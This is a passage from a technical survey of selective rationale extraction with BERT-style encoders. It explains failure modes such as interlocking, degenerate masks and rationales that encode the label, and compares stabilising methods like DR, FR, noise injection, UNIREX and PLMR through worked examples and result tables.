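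This suggests a general problem with how researchers choose their final models. Chen and colleagues kept the version with the best task performance on development data, and so did Zhang and colleagues. If the settings that give the best accuracy also give worse rationales, as they did for FR, this procedure will tend to pick a model with bad rationales. This could happen with any encoder, but the risk may be higher with BERT because a BERT predictor can stay accurate with a nearly useless rationale, as happened with RNP.

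Chen and colleagues trained on beer reviews with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that Yuan and colleagues used for BERT's layers in their own method. Nobody has reported how VIB or SPECTRA would perform in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the lower rate.

Liu and colleagues write in the MCD paper that their results with pre-trained models are "very sensitive to hyperparameter tuning", and ask other researchers to test new methods on small models until someone resolves this. That advice is reasonable for comparing two methods, but the sensitivity also gives anyone who needs a working extractor a reason to try different learning rates and numbers of epochs before giving up on BERT.

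### Experiments that bear on tuning depth

None of the experiments above varies only the number of trained layers, so they can't isolate the effect of tuning depth. Replacing a GRU with BERT changes the architecture, the pre-training, the tokenization, the number of weights and usually the learning rate. A controlled test of tuning depth may exist elsewhere in the literature. Chen and colleagues describe no frozen layers, so their low scores probably come from fully tuned models, but that doesn't show that freezing ten layers would have raised the scores.

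Yuan and colleagues tested how to divide the layers of a single BERT between selecting the rationale and making the prediction. They moved the boundary from layer 1 to layer 11, and rationales for beer aroma were best with the boundary at layer 7. Training updated all the Transformer layers at every setting, so the experiment does not compare tuning depths.

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer, because it compares a GRU with a BERT in which only the top two layers are trained. They ran 200 attack tests in all and averaged the results over five seeds.

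Before any attack, the BERT models agreed better with human rationales than the GRU models did on the datasets where systems select whole sentences, and they gained more from training on human rationales. So a BERT with only two trained layers can select better rationales than a GRU. The researchers mention no such advantage on the datasets where systems select single words, which include the beer and hotel reviews. Freezing may have protected the BERT models, or choosing among a few sentences may be an easier task. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no fully tuned BERT.

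The attacks inserted 25 tokens into each text, in five groups of five. Agreement with human rationales fell by more points for BERT than for the GRU, and BERT models also began to select more text. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider BERT's rationales easier to disturb. They also report that BERT's relative loss was smaller, because its agreement started from a higher level, so which encoder counts as more robust depends on the measure. With invented numbers, a drop from 60 to 45 is larger in points than a drop from 40 to 28, but it is a loss of 25% rather than 30%.

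The attacks also differed between encoders. The search for harmful tokens used each encoder's own vocabulary, so BERT received word fragments and symbols that a GRU with GloVe vectors never receives. The study's agreement scores aren't comparable with the F1 scores from other papers, because its printed formula for F1 divides the overlap by all the tokens that either the model or the annotators chose, which gives a lower number. For example, SPECTRA's score of 38.6 on beer reviews would correspond to an F1 of roughly 56. That is about twice what Chen and colleagues found for SPECTRA with BERT, but the table with the 38.6 doesn't list the encoder, so the score isn't evidence for freezing.

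Work outside rationale extraction offers only indirect evidence. The adapter experiments by Alderete and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues suggest that a model can perform well with far fewer trained weights. But they concern the accuracy of models that read the whole input, and RNP's accuracy stayed high even when its rationales collapsed.

A fairly simple direct test would train one extractor on one version of the data with, say, 2, 6 and 12 tuned layers, at equal sparsity and with several seeds. Each depth would need its own learning-rate search, because a rate that suits two layers may be too high for twelve. Varying the depth separately in the selector and the predictor would also help. If rationales got worse only when the predictor's lower layers were trained, the remedy would be to freeze those layers and still train the whole selector.

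## How joint training fails and how to detect it

With BERT as its encoder, RNP labeled 92.1% of the beer reviews correctly from rationales that were hardly better than random words. This can happen when the selector and predictor settle on a poor choice early in training, when the selection acts as a code for the label, or when the selected words describe the wrong aspect of the beer. A mask that keeps every word or none is easier to notice than these failures.

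### Masks that select everything or nothing

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a trained predictor has a loss of 0.20 on a six-word phrase from the middle of a 145-word review and 0.10 on the full review. With an empty mask, the predictor can do no better than output 50%, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If λ₂ is twice λ₁, the phrase incurs a penalty of 6λ₁ for its length and 4λ₁ for its two switches, or 10λ₁ in total. Its loss plus penalty is then lower than that of an empty mask only if λ₁ is below 0.049, and lower than that of the full text only if λ₁ is above 0.0007.

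A value inside this range can still fail because the predictor starts out untrained. Its loss is about 0.69 whichever tokens it receives, so the length penalty is the only consistent influence on the selector, and it lowers every token's selection probability p. The selector then recovers slowly because the expected gradient for a token's score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5.

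Penalizing the distance from a target share makes a complete collapse less likely, but a partial one can still occur while the average share stays on target. A model may average 10% by selecting a tenth of every review, or by selecting a fifth of each negative review and nothing from the positive ones. In the second case, an empty mask reveals that the review is positive. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure on images of handwritten digits, where one jointly trained model signaled ones and sevens by selecting few or no pixels.

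### Interlocking

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, describe how two networks can trap each other. The predictor trains only on what the selector picks. If the selector starts with a poor sentence, the predictor becomes good at that sentence and stays bad at the better one, so switching would raise the loss. They illustrate this with a text of two sentences and the following losses:

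| | Predictor specialized in the better sentence | Predictor specialized in the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector begins by picking each sentence half the time. The average loss is 10.5 if the predictor specializes in the better sentence and 6 if it specializes in the worse one. Training therefore pushes the predictor toward the worse sentence, and the selector can then reduce the loss from 6 to 2 by always picking that sentence. With these numbers, the two models reach the best solution only if the selector starts by picking the better sentence more than two-thirds of the time.

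Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities when the predictor is always optimal for the current selector. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in those probabilities. Using the best predictor at each point means taking the lowest of these lines, which gives a curve that can have a local minimum at each end, where training can get stuck. The theorem shows that such traps can exist, not that every extractor has one. If one predictor handled both sentences well, the loss barrier between them would disappear.

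Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, explain the same problem by splitting the predictor's loss in two:

$$H_c(Y,\hat Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)+D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\Vert\,P(\hat Y\mid Z)\big)$$

Here Z is the rationale, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction. The first term measures how uncertain the label remains for an ideal predictor that sees only the rationale. The second measures how much worse the actual predictor is than the ideal one. The selector should minimize only the first term, but it is trained to minimize the sum.

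For example, suppose a mediocre rationale makes one label 85% likely, and the predictor assigns that label exactly 85%. The loss is 0.42. A better rationale makes the label 95% likely, but the predictor has rarely been trained on such words and assigns it only 60%. The loss is then 0.53, of which 0.20 comes from the remaining uncertainty about the label and 0.33 from the predictor's error. Because this loss is higher, the selector keeps choosing the mediocre rationale.

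Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for this effect in RNP on beer appearance, with about 20% of the text selected. After roughly 100 epochs, the selector was swapping only about two tokens per text between consecutive training steps, and rationale quality had stopped improving. Training accuracy kept rising but validation accuracy did not, which suggests that the predictor was memorizing details of a nearly fixed selection.

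They also gave human-marked rationales to RNP's trained predictors on hotel reviews. In some cases, accuracy was much lower than on the selector's own choices. They take this as evidence of a poor fit because they assume that human rationales are the most informative. That assumption is a little too strong when other parts of a review also predict the label. The same pattern would also appear if the selector's choices encoded the label. Still, the comparison takes little effort, and a large gap is a clear sign of a problem.

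Liu, Deng and colleagues tried to prevent interlocking by first training the predictor on random selections for 300 epochs, so that it would judge all selections fairly. They then froze the predictor and trained the selector. The system didn't work at all, because random selections consist mostly of irrelevant words. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025) report in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* that other remedies have reduced interlocking without eliminating it.

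### Selections that encode the label

A selector reads the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A classifier reads the full review, and the selector then keeps the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor matches the full-text classifier's accuracy just by counting the selected words, but those words don't show why the review was classified as positive or negative.

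*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding through conditional dependence. Roughly, a selection encodes the label if knowing that the selector chose these words gives information about the label that the words themselves do not.

Joint training can favor selections that encode the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the text fully determines the label and there are at least as many tokens as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected tokens selects at most one token per text. The predictor can then infer the class from which token, if any, is selected. A target share of 10% rules out this extreme solution, but the selection can still encode the class because the other selected tokens can be anything.

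L2X, a jointly trained method, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. It could do this by using a code, in which the choice of pixel signals the digit. EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, tests for such a code. Random masks contain no information about the label, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code from them. Given the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

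In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) found encoding in text with two BERT-base models trained by the VIB method. The task was FEVER, which involves deciding whether a document supports or refutes a claim. This requires knowing the claim, and a BERT trained on the documents alone reached only 53% on the validation set. Holvoet trained some extractors with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim, then gave the rationales to an independent BERT trained on full texts. The table shows the best run for each setting.

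| Setting | Share of the claim selected | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the independent BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 10% sparsity | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| No penalty, 20% sparsity | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| Penalty, 10% sparsity | 0% | 82% | 49% |
| Penalty, 20% sparsity | 0% | 82% | 49% |

The independent BERT had never trained on fragments, which could explain part of its low accuracy. But the extractor's own predictor reached 82% accuracy without seeing any of the claim, when only 53% is possible from the documents alone, so the extractor's selection must have carried information about the label.

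The penalty made these extractors more likely to learn a code, but some learned one without it. Without the penalty, the extractors selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the run. A few runs that selected only 2% to 4% still reached 85% or 86% validation accuracy.

A code can also look like a sensible rationale. In another example by Zheng and colleagues, the selector first predicts the label and then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. Readers would find these words convincing but would not see how the selector made its prediction.

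A less extreme problem is that the selector may use a word to decide what else to select but leave that word out. Jethani and colleagues built data in which one variable determines which of the others matter. That variable was relevant in every example, but the jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time. Similarly, in a review of two beers, a selector could use the name of the rated beer to find the right description and pass on only the description.

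### Correlated aspects

A selector can also pick meaningful words that belong to the wrong aspect. In the MCD paper, Liu and colleagues call this feature correlation, as distinct from mask correlation, where the selection itself acts as a code. In their example, a beer has an even chance of coming from a good brand or a bad one. Good taste and good smell each have a 90% chance if the brand is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. The smell rating agrees with the actual smell 90% of the time.

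If a reviewer praises the taste, the chance that the smell is also good is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The chance of a good smell rating is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%. A predictor that reads only the comments on taste is therefore right 76% of the time, compared with 90% if it reads those on smell. The correct words still predict the rating better, but the wrong ones predict it well enough for interlocking to occur. Tests for encoding won't detect this, because an independent predictor can also use the comments on taste.

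### What a pre-trained encoder changes

Pre-training can make each of these problems worse. BERT already associates "stale" and "metallic" with bad beer, so a BERT predictor can reach a low loss using comments about any aspect. It can also fit an early selection in fewer steps, which gives the selector less time to explore. And a selector that represents the whole review well can encode a more accurate label in its selection. These mechanisms are plausible but have not been measured. Pre-training might also help, since a predictor that generalizes well to sentences it never trained on should be less likely to get stuck on an early selection.

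Yuan and colleagues tested the influence of correlated aspects. They trained a GRU classifier and a BERT classifier on one beer aspect, matched their F1 scores on that aspect, and used both to predict the other two. BERT did better on the untrained aspects in every case, and the researchers conclude that BERT strengthens spurious correlations.

Their example review suggests a narrower interpretation. The BERT classifier trained on appearance predicts positive for appearance but negative for aroma and palate. A classifier with one output can't make different predictions for the same text, so it presumably received a different passage for each aspect. If so, the test shows that BERT transfers well to comments about other aspects, but it doesn't show that BERT relies on them when the right comment is available. This transfer still matters for joint training, because the predictor will provide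 little training signal for the selector to avoid the wrong passage.

### How often BERT selects meaningless tokens

Hu and Yu, who developed G-RAT, warn that degeneration can lead to rationalization failure, in which the selected tokens are meaningless. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens to RNP on beer aroma at 20% sparsity. They count a review as a failure if the prediction is correct, the selector found few of the human-marked tokens, and a large share of its selection consists of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. (Their wording for the middle condition describes precision, but their formula is recall, which the table follows.) With BERT, the failure rates were:

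| | At least 30% function words and punctuation | At least 40% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of marked tokens found | 47.7% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| At most 30% of marked tokens found | 69.8% | 44.9% | 17.5% |

They report significantly lower rates with a GRU, whose accuracy was similar (78% against 82% for BERT).

The 12% to 17% in the last column are the better estimate, because the looser thresholds are too easy to meet. One example review contains the phrase "a nice aroma of caramel and some light hops on the nose". The full sentence has 22 tokens, and ten of them (45%) belong to the categories that count as meaningless, so a perfect rationale for that review would exceed the 40% threshold. The recall thresholds are also close to chance, since a random fifth of the text contains, on average, a fifth of the marked tokens.

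If these are the usual annotated reviews, nearly all of them are positive, so requiring a correct prediction adds little. The criterion detects bad selections but not whether they encode the label.

### Whether the token vectors become too similar

Yuan and colleagues trace both degeneration and failure to the selector's last layers. After so many layers of mixing in context, they argue, the token vectors are so alike that the selector can't tell a useful word from a comma. They measure this with the trace of the covariance matrix Σ of a text's token vectors, which adds up the variance in every dimension:

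$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2$$

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i, h̄ is the average vector, and n is the number of tokens. A small trace means the vectors lie close together. On hotel reviews, the trace was much smaller in the last layer than in the other layers for the base and large versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa.

The trace also depends on how long the vectors are. Halving every vector divides the trace by four without making any two tokens more alike in direction. If all vectors have the same length r, then

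$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{r^2}=1-\bar c$$

where c̄ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of different tokens. With an average similarity of 0.4, vectors of length 15 have a trace of 135 and vectors of length 8 have a trace of 38. BERT rescales the output of each layer with learned weights, so lengths can differ between layers and a drop of this size could come from scale alone.

Yuan and colleagues report no cosine similarities or other scale-free measure of the token vectors. They show that attention weights become more alike in later layers and cluster tightly in the last one. Attention weights always sum to one, so scale doesn't affect this comparison. But the plots cover only one head's attention weights, reduced to two dimensions. Tokens with identical attention weights can also keep different vectors, because each layer adds a token's previous vector to the result of attention.

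They also don't state whether they measured the models before or after fine-tuning. Measurements of untuned models would describe only the selector's starting point. The starting point could still matter, since Yuan and colleagues argue that the harm begins early in training. But full fine-tuning can change the last layer and move the representations of useful and useless tokens apart. A linear output head can also pick up small differences by using larger weights, although this may take longer to learn.

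MCD selects well with BERT by changing the training objective rather than the layer it selects from, which suggests that similar vectors are at most part of the cause. Yuan and colleagues' method selects best from a middle layer, which fits their explanation, but moving the selection to a later layer also leaves the predictor with fewer layers. A cleaner test would give the predictor its own full encoder and vary only the layer the selector reads from.

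### A checking procedure

No single check covers all of these failures. The following steps start with the cheapest.

1. Record the share of tokens selected in each text, separately for each label. Many empty or full masks indicate a collapse, and a clear difference between labels suggests a code.

2. Compare the share of function words and punctuation in the rationales with the share in the full texts. A fixed threshold is less useful, because ordinary sentences contain so many of them.

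3. Mark rationales in 100 or more texts, with equal numbers for each label, and compute rationale F1 along with its chance level and ceiling. If F1 varies by 30 points from text to text, 100 texts give a standard error of 3 points. Marking the other aspects too shows whether the selector prefers one of them.

4. Give the predictor the human-marked rationales. If its loss is much higher than on the selector's choices, suspect interlocking or a code.

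5. Give the predictor the full texts. In the DAR paper, Liu and colleagues compare this accuracy with rationale quality for RNP on hotel reviews, using five sets of hyperparameters. A predictor that does well on its rationales but badly on full texts has probably learned something peculiar to the selection. The check can't reveal correlated aspects, and it says little about systems that also train the predictor on full texts.

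6. Repeat the training with at least five seeds and report every run. On beer appearance, the F1 of Liu, Deng and colleagues' own method had a standard deviation of 1.5 points with a GRU and 7.9 with BERT, although the two experiments used different sparsities.

7. Test for label encoding. A small classifier that receives only the number and positions of the selected tokens should not be able to predict the label much better than chance. If it can, the mask itself gives something away, although some labels may naturally go with longer or earlier evidence. This won't catch codes that use particular words, such as a dash for every negative review.

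An independent predictor can help detect rationales that encode the label. Jethani and colleagues point out that training a new one on the selected rationales doesn't work, because it can learn the code too. A classifier trained on full texts can't learn the code, but it may do badly simply because fragments are unfamiliar. A predictor trained on texts with random words hidden, as in EVAL-X, avoids both problems if it learns the task at all. Liu, Deng and colleagues tried such training and failed, so the predictor should first be tested on the human-marked rationales. If it fails there, its low accuracy on the selector's rationales is uninformative.

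Passing this test doesn't rule out encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes rationales built from words that are statistically typical of the predicted label, using nothing else from the model being explained. On movie reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to escape detection. EVAL-X scores these words highly because they do predict the label, just as a reader would accept the three matching words in Zheng and colleagues' example.

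## Keeping joint training stable when every layer is tuned

Most remedies for interlocking slow the predictor down, give it information from the full text, or make a poor selection less useful. The table lists them roughly in the order worth trying, starting with those that need the least new code.

| Procedure | Change to training | Encoders tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the predictor | An extra stage on full texts | BERT |
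| DR | A lower learning rate for the predictor | GRU, BERT, ELECTRA |
| A2R | A second predictor that reads softly weighted words | GRU, later BERT |
| G-RAT | A module that guides the selector | GRU, later BERT |
| FR | One encoder instead of two | GRU, later BERT and ELECTRA |
| Noise injection | Random replacement of selected words | BERT |
| UNIREX | Extra losses for faithfulness and plausibility | Transformers only |
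| PLMR | One divided encoder, gradual pruning and a full-text loss | BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa |

### Pre-training the predictor on full texts

Carton and colleagues first train the predictor as an ordinary classifier on full texts, then train it together with the selector. The predictor can already use many different passages when joint training begins, so the selector gets a useful signal from the first step. Both networks were BERT-base models, with a Gumbel-Softmax mask between them. Carton and colleagues call training the predictor first an engineering trick that "appears to mitigate" the collapse of the mask, but they report no runs without it.

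An experiment in the opposite direction gives some support. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who described interlocking, gave the predictor a bad start by pre-training it only on the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained RNP for aroma with GRUs. The rationale F1 was 61.5 with 10 epochs of pre-training and 11.0 with 20. The predictor's starting point can therefore decide the result, although this doesn't prove that full texts provide a good one.

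Correlated aspects remain a risk because a classifier trained on full reviews learns the correlations and still has them when joint training begins. The extra stage should help most against empty masks and meaningless tokens, and least against rationales about the wrong aspect.

### A lower learning rate for the predictor

In *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) train the predictor more slowly than the selector and change nothing else. Their method, DR, sets the predictor's learning rate to the selector's rate multiplied by the share of tokens selected. If the selector has a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and selects 10% of the tokens, the predictor's rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

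The argument for this concerns how steeply the predictor's output can change. Let zᵢ be the rationale of a negative review and zⱼ that of a positive one, d the distance between them, and εᵢ and εⱼ the predictor's errors on them. If L is the predictor's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of distance, then

$$\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j\ge 1-d(z_i,z_j)\,L$$

Suppose the predictor outputs 0.1 for the negative review and 0.9 for the positive one, so both errors are 0.1. The product of d and L must then be at least 0.8. If both rationales consist of punctuation and are only 0.2 apart, L must be at least 4. If one rationale praises the beer and the other criticizes it, and they are 2 apart, an L of 0.4 is enough. Training can reduce the errors by making the predictor steeper or by selecting rationales that are further apart, and a slow predictor favors the latter.

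Liu and colleagues checked several steps of this argument. In hotel reviews, human-marked rationales from positive and negative reviews were much further apart than random selections. The predictor's estimated Lipschitz constant exploded when its learning rate was higher than the selector's. Limiting the constant directly with spectral normalization also improved RNP's rationales but reduced accuracy.

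The table shows rationale F1 on the decorrelated beer reviews, where the systems select about as much text as people marked.

| Aspect | RNP with GRU | DR with GRU | DR with ELECTRA-small | DR with BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 73.2 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| Aroma | 64.9 | 77.3 | 75.7 | – |
| Palate | 61.5 | 67.4 | 60.8 | – |

The two GRU systems differ only in their learning rates, so comparing them isolates the effect of that change. The difference with BERT is more striking, with RNP scoring 14.7 for appearance and DR scoring 85.0, but the RNP score comes from an earlier paper and other settings may have differed. Still, DR keeps RNP's basic design, so its score makes it hard to argue that BERT is unsuitable for joint training. Liu and colleagues are cautious because they saw no clear improvement over GRUs from the pre-trained encoders and did not know what caused the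 earlier failures.

The exact ratio seems to matter little. With GRUs, Liu and colleagues tried five learning rates for the selector and set the predictor's rate to a fifth, a tenth or a fifteenth of each. Every combination gave better rationales than equal rates. In the earlier FR paper, they found that a ratio of about one fifth worked best for beer aroma. The DR rule would give roughly one sixth there, since people marked 15.6% of the text.

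The predictor's learning rate itself has to be lower, which in PyTorch means placing the selector and predictor in separate parameter groups. Multiplying the predictor's loss by a tenth instead would hardly change the updates, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

### Guidance from the full text

A2R adds a second predictor that reads every word, weighted by the selector's attention scores, while the usual predictor reads only the highest-scoring words. Both are trained to predict the label, with a penalty (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) that grows as their outputs become more different. If the usual predictor learns to recognize a dash, its output will often differ from that of the second predictor, which reads the whole review. The soft weights also give the selector a gradient that doesn't have to be estimated through a hard selection.

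With GRUs, A2R beat RNP on beer aroma but not on palate. Liu and colleagues rewrote A2R to select single tokens and got an F1 of 63.2 for aroma, against RNP's 58.1, and 57.4 for palate, against RNP's 65.5. On short reviews with BERT, A2R scored 34.3 for appearance, 41.2 for aroma and 34.6 for palate. These scores are 5 to 9 points above RNP's but still low.

G-RAT also guides the selector, using an additional module that regularizes its choices. In GRU runs by Yuan and colleagues with about 10% of the text selected, G-RAT scored 59.1, 66.2 and 48.8 on the three aspects, 6 to 14 points above FR's published GRU scores. With BERT, however, the two methods scored about the same on aroma. The ranking of methods with GRUs is therefore a poor guide to their ranking with BERT.

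### One encoder for selection and prediction

In FR, the selector's pass over the full text also trains the encoder that the predictor uses, so the predictor is less likely to overfit to a few early selections. With GRUs, this raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 for beer appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate.

Liu and colleagues prove that at the optimum, FR's predictor gives the same output for all uninformative rationales, so it can't use them to distinguish the labels. They extend the proof to Transformers. But the proof assumes that the networks fit the data perfectly, and it counts a token as uninformative only if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label's probability unchanged. A dash may meet this definition, but a comment about taste does not, because it helps predict the appearance rating.

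Experiments with three-layer GRUs show what happens when the two networks share only some of their layers:

| Shared layers | Beer aroma, F1 | Hotel cleanliness, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (RNP) | 63.7 | 9.4 |
| First | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| First and second | 74.2 | 21.8 |
| Third | 64.1 | 34.0 |
| Second and third | 71.7 | 34.5 |
| All (FR) | 74.9 | 38.3 |

Sharing everything works best on both datasets. More surprisingly, RNP scored 9.4 on hotel cleanliness, which is what random selection would achieve, while its accuracy was 97%. With a single-layer GRU, it scored 31.6. So an encoder with no pre-trained layers can also collapse when it gets deeper, and pre-training can't be the only cause.

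Sharing an encoder between selection and prediction wasn't enough to make FR reliable with BERT or ELECTRA. It also makes FR hard to combine with DR, which uses a different learning rate for each task.

The next table compares four methods, all using GRUs, after deliberately bad pre-training. In the first four rows, the predictor was pre-trained only on first sentences. In the last row, Liu and colleagues pre-trained the selector to signal the label by selecting or leaving out the first token, until this signal was about 75% accurate.

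| Bad start | RNP | A2R | FR | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, predictor, 10 epochs | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Aroma, predictor, 20 epochs | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 | 76.8 |
| Palate, predictor, 10 epochs | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 68.2 |
| Palate, predictor, 20 epochs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| Palate, selector | 8.8 | – | 51.0 | 59.7 |

An F1 of 0.6 is far below chance, presumably because the selector kept choosing first sentences, which rarely mention palate. DR recovers best in every row, although the scores come from three different papers. FR also recovers well here but fails with BERT, so passing this test doesn't guarantee stability with a pre-trained encoder.

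### Noise injection and the comparison of frozen and tuned selectors

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, replace some of the selected words with random ones before passing the text to the predictor, but only during training. If the selector has learned to signal a positive review by selecting a comma, the noise often replaces that comma, which makes it a less useful signal.

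The replacement mostly affects words with a low TF-IDF score. This score is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, so punctuation and function words score low. Let gᵢ be the distance between word i's score and the highest score in the text, ḡ the average of these distances, and p the chosen noise level. The probability of replacing word i is then

$$p_i=p\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g}$$

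Suppose the average distance is 3 and p is 0.2. A full stop with a distance of 4.5 then has a 30% chance of replacement, while the word with the highest score is never replaced. The method can therefore disrupt codes that use punctuation, but not a selector that first predicts the label and then picks distinctive words to match it.

Storek and colleagues added the noise to a BERT version of A2R that selected 20% of the tokens. They trained on 40,000 IMDB reviews and tested on 2,000 annotated reviews from ERASER. They also compared a selector whose BERT was completely frozen with one whose BERT was tuned, so their results are the most direct evidence on freezing from any of these procedures. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

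| Selector's BERT | Noise | Accuracy | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 85.0 (0.8) | 30.0 (0.5) |
| Frozen | Yes | 85.8 (1.1) | 30.5 (0.6) |
| Tuned | No | 82.4 (8.6) | 27.6 (3.0) |
| Tuned | Yes | 87.9 (1.8) | 33.3 (0.8) |

The precision and recall behind these scores imply that people marked about 9% of the text, so random selection would score about 13 and perfect selection about 63.

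Without noise, the frozen selector did better by 2.4 points. The standard error is about 1.4, so this difference is only weak evidence that tuning does harm. The evidence of instability is clearer. A single failed run could explain the average and standard deviation in the third row, since four runs with an accuracy of about 86% and one with 67% would produce both.

With noise, the tuned selector scored 2.8 points higher (standard error below 0.5). Tuning the selector therefore helped, but only once training had been stabilized. The experiment didn't include a selector with only the top two layers tuned, so it doesn't show whether that would have been enough. Freezing the selector also affected A2R's second predictor, because it uses the selector's token vectors.

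On the ERASER datasets, noise raised F1 from 36.4 to 38.6 on Movies, from 19.3 to 23.8 on MultiRC and from 36.7 to 39.5 on FEVER, but accuracy on FEVER fell from 82.1% to 78.2%. The best noise level ranged from 0.05 on FEVER to 0.3 on MultiRC, so it is one more setting to tune. Storek and colleagues also found that the selector sometimes left out common words that belonged in the rationale, such as "film", and that noise made some training runs less predictable.

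In the same Movies results, A2R scored 36.4 with BERT and without noise, and 34.9 with its original GRUs. The reported advantage of BERT over GRUs is therefore 1.5 points here, which is smaller than the BERT version's standard deviation of 2.8.

### The combined losses of UNIREX

Chan and colleagues avoid the problem in a different way, by letting the predictor read the full text. A predictor trained on full texts can't become dependent on a few early selections. UNIREX, their framework, then adds losses that tie the prediction to the rationale:

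$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha_f L_{\text{faith}}+\alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The faithfulness loss penalizes the predictor for high sufficiency scores and low comprehensiveness scores. The plausibility loss compares the selector's scores with human-marked rationales. The weights α_f and α_p set how much each loss counts.

The faithfulness loss updates the predictor and the plausibility loss updates the selector, because no gradient passes through the choice of the top-scoring tokens. With two separate encoders, the selector therefore learns only from human rationales, and the predictor learns to rely on whatever the selector picks. With a shared encoder, each loss also changes weights that the other network uses. Chan and colleagues describe this as an approximation of end-to-end training.

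They tested only Transformers, on SST, Movies, CoS-E, MultiRC and e-SNLI. They introduced a score called normalized relative gain, which combines task performance, faithfulness and plausibility. Their best configuration beat the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% on this score. A combined score can improve even when one criterion gets worse, so readers who care mainly about one of the three need its separate results.

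UNIREX suits projects that need high accuracy and have at least a few human-marked rationales. Chan and colleagues report that a small number of marked examples is enough to produce plausible rationales. However, UNIREX loses the guarantee that unselected words have no influence on the label. Training only encourages faithfulness, so it has to be measured afterwards. Training also takes more compute, because the predictor has to process each text in full, without the rationale, and as the rationale alone.

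### PLMR: how it selects and predicts

PLMR is the method of Yuan and colleagues, who designed it specifically for pre-trained encoders. They blame the collapse on token vectors that become too similar in BERT's last layers, so they select words from a middle layer. In the main experiments, a review passes through one BERT-base as follows:

1. Layers 1 to 5 process the full text as usual.

2. Layer 6 also processes the full text. A small network (layer normalization and one linear layer) then gives each token a keep-or-drop decision through Gumbel-Softmax, and multiplying by this mask sets the dropped tokens' vectors to zero.

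3. Layer 7 repeats this with the remaining tokens. A token dropped after layer 6 stays dropped, and the tokens that survive both steps are the rationale.

4. Layers 8 to 12 process the rationale. The average of their output vectors goes to a linear layer that predicts the label.

Each pruning step has a target share of tokens to keep, which falls linearly from step to step. If the decline starts from the full text and the final target is 10%, about 55 tokens of a 100-token review remain after layer 6 and 10 after layer 7. The usual penalties on length and scattered words apply at both steps. Pruning in stages is meant to remove irrelevant words before they mix further with the useful ones.

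During training, layers 8 to 12 also predict the label from the full text. With L_r as the loss on the rationale, L_x as the loss on the full text and L_s as the penalties on the mask, the total is

$$L=L_r+L_x+\lambda\,h(L_r-L_x)+L_s$$

The third term is the matching loss, in which h is an increasing function. It is supposed to keep the two predictions close while the rationales are poor, and later to favor rationales that give better predictions than the full text.

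The choice of h needs care in a reimplementation. Yuan and colleagues suggest h(x) = x or h(x) = aˣ, and set λ to 1. With h(x) = x, the total becomes L_r + L_x + L_r − L_x + L_s, or 2L_r + L_s, so the full-text loss L_x cancels out. With h(x) = eˣ, the effective weight on L_x is 1 − e^(L_r − L_x), which is negative whenever the rationale predicts worse than the full text. Training would then worsen the full-text prediction when it should be guiding the selector. An implementation can prevent both problems by treating L_x as a constant inside h, so that no gradient flows through it there. Readers can check the public code to see which version produced the published scores.

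PLMR uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the Transformer layers and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the new linear layers, which start from random weights and have to change more. Unlike DR, it uses the same rates for the selecting and predicting layers.

### PLMR: scores and ablations

The main comparison with other BERT systems uses beer reviews of at most 120 tokens, with 10% of the text selected. CR, the method from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, is the best of the older systems in this comparison.

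| Rationale F1 | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
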